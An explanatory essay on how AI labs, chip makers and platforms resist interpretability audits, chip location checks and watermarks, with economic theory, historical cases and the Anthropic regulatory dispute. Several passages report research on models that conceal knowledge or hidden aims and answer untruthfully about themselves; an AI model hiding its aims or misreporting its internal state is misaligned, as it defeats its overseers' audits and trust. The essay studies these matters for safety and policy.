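# When Established Companies Resist AI Safety Tools, and What Has Overcome Such Resistance

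## The safety tools, the established firms and what counts as blocking

A safety tool is a technology or technical procedure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from a product. Examples include airbags in cars and cigarettes that go out when a smoker falls asleep. Companies adopt many such tools without resistance. They are more likely to resist a tool that, besides raising the product's price, also reduces sales, exposes secrets or limits what the company may do next.

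Three tools for artificial intelligence (AI) can have these effects: outside audits of the inner workings of AI models, checks on the location of AI chips, and hidden marks in AI-made text, images and sound. All three need the cooperation of companies that they could harm. The outcomes of similar earlier conflicts over cars, cigarettes and company accounts are known.

### What the three tools do

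In an interpretability audit, outsiders examine an AI model's internal workings as well as its answers. Most audits examine only the answers the model gives to the auditor's questions. An interpretability audit also examines the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a given question). The aim is to find faults that the answers do not show, such as a bias or a hidden aim. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), the internal method often found substantial bias where tests of the answers alone found little. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gives a plainer example, chosen by the researchers for its clarity. When a user asked a model to state the user's gender, the model replied that it had no information, but its activations carried a strong signal for "female". For *Reference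 Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to promote a fictional dessert brand, then searched the internals and found features tied to the brand's name. If a company keeps its model's weights private, an interpretability audit requires the company's consent, because only the company can give access to them.

Location verification is a check that an AI chip is in the country or site where it is permitted to be. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and the immediate concern is smuggling, because buyers abroad can resell or move the chips after export. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare several checks, from visits by inspectors to a method that times a chip's reply to a server at a known place. Visits can fail if inspectors are shown fakes. In a 2026 indictment,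 US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro set out non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of machines already shipped to China. For the timing method, chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD would write the software and run the servers, while exporters or the chips' users would start each check. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that location checks also serve a longer-term purpose, because a government that has lost track of the chips could not enforce a later limit on AI development. Barnett therefore wants checks that owners cannot switch off.

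A provenance watermark is a hidden signal in AI-made text, images or sound that lets a detector identify where it came from. It is meant to reduce deception, including disinformation and faked photographs. In text, the mark is a slight shift in the model's choice of words, which readers cannot see. The European Union's AI Act has required such marking since 2 August 2026. The duty falls on providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026). Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The European Commission has a code of practice with separate sections for these providers and for deployers, the organisations that use such systems. Online platforms matter as well, because ordinary viewers learn nothing from a hidden mark until the platform turns it into a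 visible label.

### The incumbents

An incumbent is a company or organised group whose sales, market share, secrecy or influence a new tool could weaken. For interpretability audits, the incumbents are AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which guard their models' weights and training methods and compete on speed of release. For location checks, they are chip makers, especially Nvidia, whose foreign customers may not want American chips that report their location. For watermarks, they are the AI labs and platforms such as Instagram and TikTok, which depend on people's attention to posts.

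Trade associations act for many of these companies at once. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, as its vice president Isaacs (2025) told the Senate Finance Committee, and nearly two-thirds of chip firms elsewhere. A company can oppose a bill through such a body without putting its own name to the objection, which makes its private view hard to establish. AI labs also have political influence of their own. Barnett expects that influence to grow and the labs to lobby against restraint, and cites one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that aimed to discredit critics. This forecast starts from lobbying that is on record, but it comes from a party to the dispute, since Barnett argues for keeping a halt to AI development possible.

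Established companies do not always resist safety measures. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that leaders of the American aviation industry championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aeroplanes would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. They expect some AI developers to see a similar advantage in audits, which could help a careful company win government contracts and get cheaper insurance. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location-checking technology, although a company can build a tool and still dislike a law that makes it compulsory.

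### What counts as blocking

Blocking is action by an organised group that stops, delays or weakens the adoption of a safety tool. Merely declining to buy a tool does not count as blocking. The effect on adoption is usually harder to prove than the existence of the group or the action it took.

The Chip Security Act shows why. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives in May 2025. It would make chip makers include location technology before export, Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The current draft would also accept inspections or statements by companies. In March 2026 John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), opposed the bill in *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But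 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

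The SIA is an organised group and, on this record, has attempted to block the bill, but nobody has yet shown whether its efforts delayed or weakened it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in the same month as the SIA's statement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version allows more time than the original did, and assumes without evidence that industry pressure was the reason. By November the bill was a candidate for inclusion in the Senate's annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a slate of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

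Whether a group has blocked a tool depends only on what the group did, not on its motive or the tool's merit. A group that stops a dangerous or useless tool has still blocked it, even though it has done the public a service. Whether the group was right to do so is a separate judgement that comes afterwards.

### Three things that resemble blocking

The first is slow adoption of an immature tool. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, the highest of which would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. A lab that has never undergone an audit at those levels is not blocking, because nobody can yet perform one. Immaturity can also serve as a pretext. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, complains that trade associations want location checks validated at global scale before any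 law requires them, even though only deployment could prove that they work at that scale. The complaint has force, but a request for more testing can be sincere. Such a request is more credible when the objector names a trial that would settle the matter and helps to run it.

Users' refusal to adopt a safety tool can look like blocking, since in both cases a tool exists and goes unused. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement with media falls significantly once people know that AI made it. Suppose that an illustrator reads this and moves to an image generator that adds no watermark, and a thousand others do the same. They have all refused the watermark, but they are not blocking it, because no group has organised them and they have not stopped anyone else from adopting it. If a platform association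 used the same evidence to ask a legislature for weaker labelling rules, that would be an attempt at blocking.

People may also honestly disagree about whether a tool works or what its drawbacks are. When Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text, critics argued that any interference with word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the code's threshold of 200 tokens (about 150 words) deals with this. Anthropic, which has to install the watermark, also says that it has no practical effect on quality. Since Anthropic has the most obvious commercial reason to complain, its defence of the tool is fair evidence that the disagreement is honest. It is not proof, because a company that must comply anyway has reason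 to reassure its customers.

Honest disagreement and blocking often occur together, and when they do, they should be judged separately. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers who found a flaw in a chip's location mechanism might learn where chips in sensitive government and military systems are. This engineering claim can be tested, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes a partial answer in the draft bill, which directs the commerce secretary to ensure that the mechanisms introduce no exploitable weakness. If a lobbyist repeats the warning to defeat the bill, the lobbying is an attempt to block, but the warning is no less likely to be true.

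### Four questions, in order

Anyone trying to predict or address resistance should first ask who loses from the tool and what they lose. A company worried about its secrets will fight different provisions from one worried about its exports, and may accept different terms.

The next step is to decide whether the objection is sound, before choosing any strategy. If it is, the right response is to repair the tool or drop it, because a campaign that overcomes a sound objection leaves the public with a bad tool.

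The right measure depends on why companies resist the tool. If each company would accept it as long as its rivals did too, a rule that binds them all may be enough. Brundage and colleagues see this problem in voluntary audits, where developers who take part bear costs that the others avoid. If the problem is instead that outsiders bear the harm, making the company pay for it may work better.

Finally, a company can comply with a rule requiring a safety tool without the tool doing its job. Rehman observes that the Chip Security Act would count "periodic" audits of a site as a sufficient check, and that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Similarly, Ball points out that a provider can watermark its output and fully meet the EU's marking duty while most people have no access to a detector that can read the watermark.

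### Why cars, cigarettes and finance, and where the comparison fails

All three older industries had powerful companies, a recognised harm and a remedy that those companies had reason to resist. Enough time has passed to see what changed the companies' position and whether the remedy worked. Each industry also resembles one part of the AI problem. Airbags and exhaust controls had to go inside the product, as location checks and watermarks do. Fire-safe cigarettes required a few large manufacturers to change a design they sold everywhere, and AI labs facing a law in a single state are in roughly the same position. In finance, outsiders had to see confidential records, and Brundage and colleagues cite the industry's long practice of auditing as evidence that independent examiners can handle highly sensitive information. They also warn that audits can fail, as they did at Enron and Wirecard,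 and blame such failures on auditors' dependence on a few large clients.

Many of the AI tools are less proven than the airbag was, which should limit what anyone infers from these cases. Engineers could crash a car with a dummy in it and measure what happened. Researchers who study hidden aims in AI models mostly have to plant the aims themselves, and even then their results conflict. *Pando* (2026) is a set of tests that compares looking inside a model with questioning it. When the model explained itself truthfully, questioning it worked at least as well as every internal method. When it didn't, most internal methods still failed to help. An AI lab that doubts the value of an interpretability audit therefore has better grounds than a carmaker that doubted a crash test.

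AI safety tools and the systems they check also change within months. A crash test result stays valid as long as the factory builds the same car, but Brundage and colleagues warn that the findings of an AI audit may mislead within days or weeks, because developers keep altering the model and the software around it. Delay and writing today's technique into law therefore do more harm than they did with cars. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose its requirement but defines acceptable techniques as those feasible on the date of enactment, so the standard could be a year old when it takes effect.

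## Working out who loses from a safety tool and who gains

Predicting resistance starts with listing what each company would lose if it had to adopt the tool. The kind of loss matters as well as the size, because companies will accept compensation for some losses but not others. Most losses fall into five kinds.

### Five kinds of loss

Fitting costs, such as parts, engineers' time or a secure room where auditors can work, are the easiest to see. A company can estimate them in advance, pass some on to customers and accept a subsidy for the rest, so arguments about them tend to end in a deal over deadlines and money.

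How many sales a company would lose by adopting a safety tool depends on how customers react, which nobody knows beforehand. OpenAI's own survey suggested that nearly a third of ChatGPT users would use it less if it watermarked text and a rival didn't, and Nvidia has to consider how its Chinese customers would react. Outsiders can't easily check claims of lost sales because companies keep their data on customer reactions private.

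Some tools expose a company to legal liability by revealing dangers in its products. Courts generally treat a company that knew of a danger and kept selling more harshly than one that did not know, so a tool that finds faults can leave its owner worse off even when it works. Cigarette makers held back safer designs partly because they feared that selling one would amount to admitting that their other cigarettes were dangerous. If an interpretability audit recorded a hidden aim in a model already on sale, plaintiffs could use that record as strong evidence against the company.

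A company also loses some control over its products if a safety tool gives an outsider a say in when they ship or where they go. This may cost the company nothing in the first year. A chip maker, for example, might worry less about location checks themselves than about the export limits a government could enforce once it knew where every chip was.

Lastly, a tool can help a company's rivals. An auditor might leak a training method, or customers might move to a competitor that the rule does not cover.

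| Kind of loss | Interpretability audit | Location check on a chip | Watermark on AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting costs | Secure access, staff time | Software, servers, follow-up of failed checks | Small for most providers |
| Lost sales | Later releases | Foreign buyers who distrust a chip that reports its position | Users who want text that passes as their own |
| Liability from knowledge | A written record of faults | Evidence that the seller knew where chips went | A link from a harmful fake to the model that made it |
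| Freedom to decide | Outsiders' say over release | Easier enforcement of later limits | Little |
| Openings for rivals | Leaked weights or methods | Foreign chips without checks | Models that add no mark |

It is best to fill in such a list company by company, because one tool can affect two firms in the same industry differently. A developer that already publishes its model's weights has few secrets for an auditor to leak. But a strict watermarking requirement could hurt that developer more than a closed rival, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can remove the step that adds the watermark.

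The list also needs a column for gains. The public usually gains most in total, but smaller groups may gain more per head. These groups include the firms that sell the tool, whoever now pays for the harm it is meant to prevent, and sometimes an established company whose rivals would suffer more than it would.

### How existing profits and power raise the stakes

Two companies can face the same rule and the same compliance costs and still have unequal reasons to resist. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained one of those reasons in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which compared what a cost-saving invention is worth to a monopolist and to a firm in a competitive industry. The monopolist gains less because part of the new profit replaces profit it was already earning.

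Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from its present product and would earn $130 million from a safer one. Switching would gain it $30 million a year, while a newcomer with no product to replace would gain the whole $130 million. If the safer product costs $50 million a year to develop and support, only the newcomer has reason to make it.

That explains why a company might not develop a tool, but not why it would block one. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), showed that the incumbent's position changes once a newcomer is ready to launch. If the incumbent's present $100 million a year would fall to perhaps $40 million after the newcomer arrived, it has $60 million a year to protect. They found that a monopolist in this position may patent the new product first and then leave the patent unused.

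Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000) puts more weight on power than on income in explaining why groups block new technology. A group strong enough to stop a technology should usually be strong enough to allow it and tax the gains, which would leave the group richer. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the group may block it anyway because the technology may also weaken the group politically, and then nobody would have to keep any promise to compensate it. Groups with secure power have no need to block a technology and groups without power can't, so the most likely blockers are groups with real power that would not survive the change. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast the landed elites of Britain and Germany, who let industry grow, with those of Russia and Austria-Hungary, who held it back.

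The original argument is about aristocracies and states, so applying it to companies is a stretch. Still, an AI lab's political position rests partly on knowing things that officials do not, and on deciding for itself when to release a model. If the theory carries over, a lab will bargain over the price of an audit but resist giving the auditor a veto, even if all its expenses are covered. This suggests a simple test: offer to cover the company's measurable losses. If it refuses, it was probably worried about something else.

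### Whether the losers can organise

Even a large loss leads to a campaign only if somebody finds it worthwhile to pay for one. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A successful campaign benefits every member of the affected group, including those who did nothing. A member will pay for it alone only if their own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost, which can happen in a group with one very large member. In a group of a dozen or so, perhaps no member would gain enough to pay alone, but each notices when another stops contributing, and they may agree to share the cost. In a very large group, no single contribution makes a visible difference, so Olson expected such groups to stay unorganised unless people were forced to join or got a private reward for joining, such as cheap insurance or a trade journal.

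An invented example shows how lopsided the incentives can be. A safety tool is worth $5 to each of 100 million people, or $500 million in all, and would cost one firm $200 million, so society gains $300 million if the firm adopts it. For $10 million, the firm can run a campaign that cuts the chance of adoption by 20 percentage points. The campaign saves the firm an expected $40 million (20% of $200 million), leaving it $30 million ahead. Each citizen's expected loss is only $1 (20% of $5), so hardly anyone will write to a legislator about it.

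If the same loss were split equally among 20 firms, each would stand to lose $10 million. The campaign would be worth only $2 million to each firm and would still cost $10 million, so none would pay for it alone. A trade association could fund it by charging each firm $500,000, which would leave every member with a profit of $1.5 million.

| Who decides | What the campaign is worth to them | What they would pay | Do they pay? |
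|---|---|---|---|
| One firm that bears the whole loss | $40 million | $10 million | Yes |
| One of 20 equal firms, acting alone | $2 million | $10 million | No |
| One of 20 equal firms, through an association | $2 million | $0.5 million | Yes, if enough others do |
| One citizen, towards an equal counter-campaign | $1 | 10 cents | Rarely, since 10 cents alone changes nothing |

In general, a firm will pay for the campaign alone when its loss, multiplied by the cut in the chance of adoption, exceeds the campaign's cost. Here that means a loss of more than $50 million. If one of the 20 firms bore $60 million of the total loss, the campaign would be worth $12 million to it, and it would go ahead without the others. Before joining a fight with an industry, it therefore helps to know how unevenly the loss falls as well as how many firms there are.

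Each member of the association also has a reason to leave. A firm that leaves saves its $500,000 and keeps the $2 million benefit as long as the others continue the campaign. Even if only six members remain, the campaign is still worth funding, at about $1.7 million each. An existing association also has staff, offices and members who joined for other reasons. The Semiconductor Industry Association, for example, already existed when it opposed the Chip Security Act.

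The campaign costs the hypothetical society as a whole $60 million in expected benefit, plus $10 million in spending that produces nothing. Economists call such spending rent-seeking, which means making money through political or legal manipulation at the expense of wider welfare. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) traces the idea to Gordon Tullock in 1967 and credits Anne Krueger with popularizing it in 1974.

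George Stigler applied this reasoning to regulation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which treats regulation as something politicians supply in return for votes and money. An industry may want a subsidy, a barrier against new competitors, a curb on substitute products or help in fixing prices. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, the industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. One of his tests used American states' truck weight limits from the early 1930s, which were supposedly meant to protect roads. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and stricter where railways carried freight over distances short enough for trucks to compete.

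Stigler's "as a rule" leaves room for exceptions, and there have been large ones. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980 over the objections of most established firms in both industries. Many people still apply Stigler's reasoning to AI. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites Olson and Stigler to argue that the largest technology companies will shape any rules written specially for them. Dickinson would rather leave AI to the general law of negligence, contract and fraud. The argument is a reason to be suspicious of a new rule, but it does not settle whether the rule would be worse than having none, since incumbents also get what they want when they are unregulated.

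### When an incumbent wants the rule

A safety rule can also benefit the incumbent, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rule adds $1 to a leading firm's cost per unit and $3 to its smaller rivals' cost. The rivals cut production, and the market price rises by $2. After paying for the rule, the leader earns $1 more per unit. It doesn't need to drive rivals out of business to gain, and it avoids the early losses of selling below cost to ruin them.

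Fixed costs usually produce this result, because they take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A testing requirement that cost every AI developer $20 million a year would take 40% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $50 million. In August 2026, Anthropic was on course for revenue of $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). The same requirement would take about 0.03% of that.

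Incumbents who want a rule for this reason often have allies who sincerely believe in it. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described this kind of alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because legal shops had to close for the day. The Baptists gave the public a reason for the bans that the bootleggers could not have given.

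The bootleggers' support had no bearing on whether Sunday closing was a good law, but an ally of this kind can distort a law's details. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes such a case. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States joined environmentalists in backing a rule that pushed every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke. A simple limit on emissions would have let power companies buy cleaner western coal instead, often at lower cost. Under the rule, the eastern producers kept their customers and the public paid more than necessary for clean air.

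### The dispute over Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for a federal AI law, and critics immediately accused him of wanting it for the bootleggers' reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the labs, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and slower development of frontier AI. The law might make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). It would also let the government block training or release.

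David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", which means steering regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. He argued that the proposals impose fixed costs that big labs can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot. This is Salop and Scheffman's argument. Sacks had been making the accusation for over a year. In October 2025 he said that Anthropic's capture strategy relied on frightening people, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. By March 2026 he allowed that the company's motive might be ideological but thought the effect was the same, because the rules would protect large companies from newcomers, according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026).

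The most concrete part of the charge concerns the threshold in a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress in the autumn. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier system. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts this at about a hundredth of what the leading models use. The gap would be narrower if those models use less computing power than outsiders suppose. But training gets cheaper and larger every year, so a fixed threshold will catch more and more companies it was not meant to cover. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks conceded in October that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. The two sides are closer on this point than their language suggests, and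 a higher or rising threshold would meet much of the objection.

Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Kahn reports that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most capable models. Exempt start-ups avoid the fixed cost of complying. The strength of this reply therefore depends on where a bill sets the exemptions. VandeHei and Allen attribute a different reply to Sacks to safety advocates, who say that small models carry risks too, especially models that anyone can download and alter. The two replies are hard to reconcile, because a law that covers those models would burden small developers. Its supporters would have to argue that the safety benefits justify that burden.

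Better evidence comes from the parts of the outline that an industry seeking protection would be unlikely to request. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that federal law should be mainly a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued. Under Stigler's theory, we would expect the industry to seek a single national law that overrides stricter state laws, along with a shield against liability. A government power to stop training also falls first on whoever is training the largest models.

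Anthropic has also accepted some losses without a law requiring it to. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, and Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who favours much stricter rules, replies that it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't. A six-week delay is expensive for a company in a race, but not enough to prove much about its motives.

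When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied that labs that want to go slower should do so. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, quotes him telling them to stop pretending that they need permission. But slowing down is a collective action problem, because a lab that slows alone loses customers to the others and leaves the danger roughly unchanged. That is a good reason to want a binding rule, though it would be a poor excuse for refusing every precaution that a lab could take alone with little loss.

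Kahn makes a broader defence by comparison with restaurant hygiene rules. Chains probably find these rules easier to follow than a family café does, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. Kahn is right that a rule can favour large firms without harming the public, so its critics have to show that it does both. But losing one possible challenger at the frontier of AI, where there are only a handful of companies, would matter more than losing a few restaurants in a city with thousands.

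### The opposite complaint

Six weeks earlier, safety advocates had accused Anthropic of self-interest for the opposite reason. The draft bill with the 10²⁵ threshold leaked to Politico in October. It would have let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

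Under the draft, labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and evaluators needed no licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026) judged in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law, and read it as a victory for Anthropic's business interests.

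Anthropic called the wording on state laws in its draft bill "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that lawmakers had asked to see the company's published ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, agrees that a draft need not include everything its sponsor wants, but thinks this one is a bad starting point for negotiation.

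Sacks thought the draft covered too many companies, and the safety advocates thought it did too little to restrain the biggest ones. Both can be right. A law that puts modest paperwork on many developers and few real restraints on the leaders is what a self-interested leader would draft. The November outline, with its speed limits and freedom for states, looks much less like that. The company may have changed its mind under criticism, or it may always have asked for more in public than in private. Its next draft will be better evidence than another essay.

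Nobody can yet call any of this regulatory capture in the full sense, because Congress has passed nothing. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that a match between a rule and an industry's wishes does not prove capture. He says anyone alleging it must also state what the public interest required and show that the industry's deliberate efforts moved the rule away from it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the term for a different reason, arguing that big companies don't need to capture rules they came up with themselves.

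The accusers' interests belong on the list too. Sacks built his career investing in start-ups, which gain from light rules. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, calls the charge convenient for some of Anthropic's rivals. Albergotti also thinks Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about danger. That may well be true, but a sincere person can still propose a rule that shuts out competitors.

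### Influence without a bill

Companies can shape oversight well before anyone drafts a law. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies do this. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control over information. Seven mentioned the prestige that makes officials defer to companies, and seven mentioned companies' influence on the media. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak or lopsided rules, or none at all. This is nearly the opposite of Sacks's fear, though the interviews reflect what 17 experts suspect and can't show how often capture happens.

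Companies can use safety tools to argue against oversight. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, describes two ways to do this. The first is to use a technique to argue that an existing law does not apply. Federated learning, for instance, trains a model on data that stays on users' own devices, so a company can claim that it never collected the data and has none of the duties that come with collecting it. The second is to present evaluations and alignment methods (techniques for making a model behave as intended) as proof that the industry can regulate itself, which draws officials towards voluntary standards that the companies control.

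A company that adopts a tool early may therefore be sincere, or it may be trying to prevent a law, and the tool may work in either case. One way to learn the company's motive is to ask whether it would support a law requiring the tool it already uses, with outsiders checking that the tool works. A company that refuses may have a sound reason, such as a technique that is still changing, but it should be able to state that reason.

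*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control the information officials receive by swamping them with technical material that nobody else can match. The study examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But the study counted citations without tracing their effect on the final rules, and earlier work that it reviews found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, do influence the outcome. Public comments also would not include a draft bill given privately to a few congressional offices.

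### Where the method fails

A company acts on what it believes it will lose, and it may be wrong. Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the home video recorder, which they expected to ruin their business. They lost in the Supreme Court in 1984, and within a few years home video was earning the studios more than cinemas did. An analyst who had correctly worked out the studios' interests in 1976 would have wrongly predicted that they would welcome the machine. A forecast of a company's behaviour should therefore rely on the company's own estimate of its losses, and its warnings to investors are a better guide to that estimate than its speeches. The analyst's estimate is useful later, if there is a chance of persuading the company that it has miscalculated.

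The invented lobbying example also makes the arithmetic look more certain than it is. No lobbyist knows that a campaign will cut the chance of adoption by 20 points. If the true figure were 4 points, the campaign would be worth $8 million to the firm, less than it cost. Companies may run such campaigns anyway, out of habit or because they already pay the lobbyists.

It can also be unclear whose interests count as the company's. According to reporting by Madison Mills that VandeHei and Allen cite, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones. Investors waiting for a share sale would probably disagree. Even the people who speak for a company may not yet have a common position. When Anthropic's draft leaked, Cimino said that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that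 staff were still working out whether they could turn them into legal language.

Companies compete for staff, so staff can change what a company finds profitable. Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much recruits care. For a lab whose researchers are scarce and have strong views, a forecast should list staff and owners separately, with what each group loses and how it can influence the company.

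## Telling a sound objection from a self-serving one

A company will predictably object to a tool that threatens its interests, but the objection may still be true. Carmakers had money to lose when they warned about airbags, and early airbags did kill some children. It helps to ask five questions about an objection. Do independent experts share it? Does the company say the same in private? Does the company already use the tool for its own purposes? Can it name evidence that would change its mind? Does it offer an alternative that would work? The answer to any of these can mislead. Companies also tend to raise several objections at once (the danger is small, the tool doesn't work, the price is ruinous), and one may be sound even if the others aren't.

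### Independent experts and the vinyl chloride limit

An objection is probably sound if experts with nothing at stake share it, and a company that can find no such expert has a weak case. But people who know an industry's technology have often learned it from the industry. The American limit on vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, shows how badly relying on such experts can mislead officials.

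By early 1974, researchers had recently linked vinyl chloride gas to a rare liver cancer in workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets American workplace rules, allowed 500 parts per million (ppm) in factory air at the time, and that year it proposed to allow no detectable amount. A trade-press report in ToxicDocs, an archive of industry papers, quotes the plastics industry's association calling this "excessively and unrealistically restrictive". Chemical makers had already argued in March that any limit below 50 ppm would mean "liquidation of a major industry", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. Another clipping in ToxicDocs reports an industry prediction that 2.2 million jobs would be lost, but that figure assumed all vinyl chloride processing would shut down, which nobody had ordered.

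OSHA settled on 1 ppm in October 1974. Its own technical consultant had agreed with the industry that so strict a limit was infeasible, and had estimated the cost at about $1 billion. A federal appeals court rejected the claim of infeasibility in January 1975, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA* (1975). *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, puts actual spending at $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of the forecast. The main producers complied fully within 18 months. Most of their measures were foreseeable, such as sealing leaks and improving ventilation, but within a year they also had a new process for stripping leftover gas out of the plastic, which improved both production and safety. The industry lost a little capacity.

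An official who had trusted the consultant would have dropped a good rule. Officials can reduce this risk by asking where an expert's data came from and whether the expert considered methods that nobody was selling yet.

OSHA's later limit on lead shows the opposite risk. In 1978 the agency cut the permitted level from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, partly in the hope of new smelting technology. The technology never spread among companies that recycle lead, and the only American smelter using one of the promised processes went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. The Office of Technology Assessment found that lead levels in the air of most of these plants still exceeded even the old limit in 1994. The companies relied mainly on respirators and hygiene to protect workers. Those who had doubted that engineering alone could meet the new limit were largely right.

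### How cost forecasts have fared

One famous case can't show whether industries usually exaggerate costs. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecast and actual costs for 28 rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

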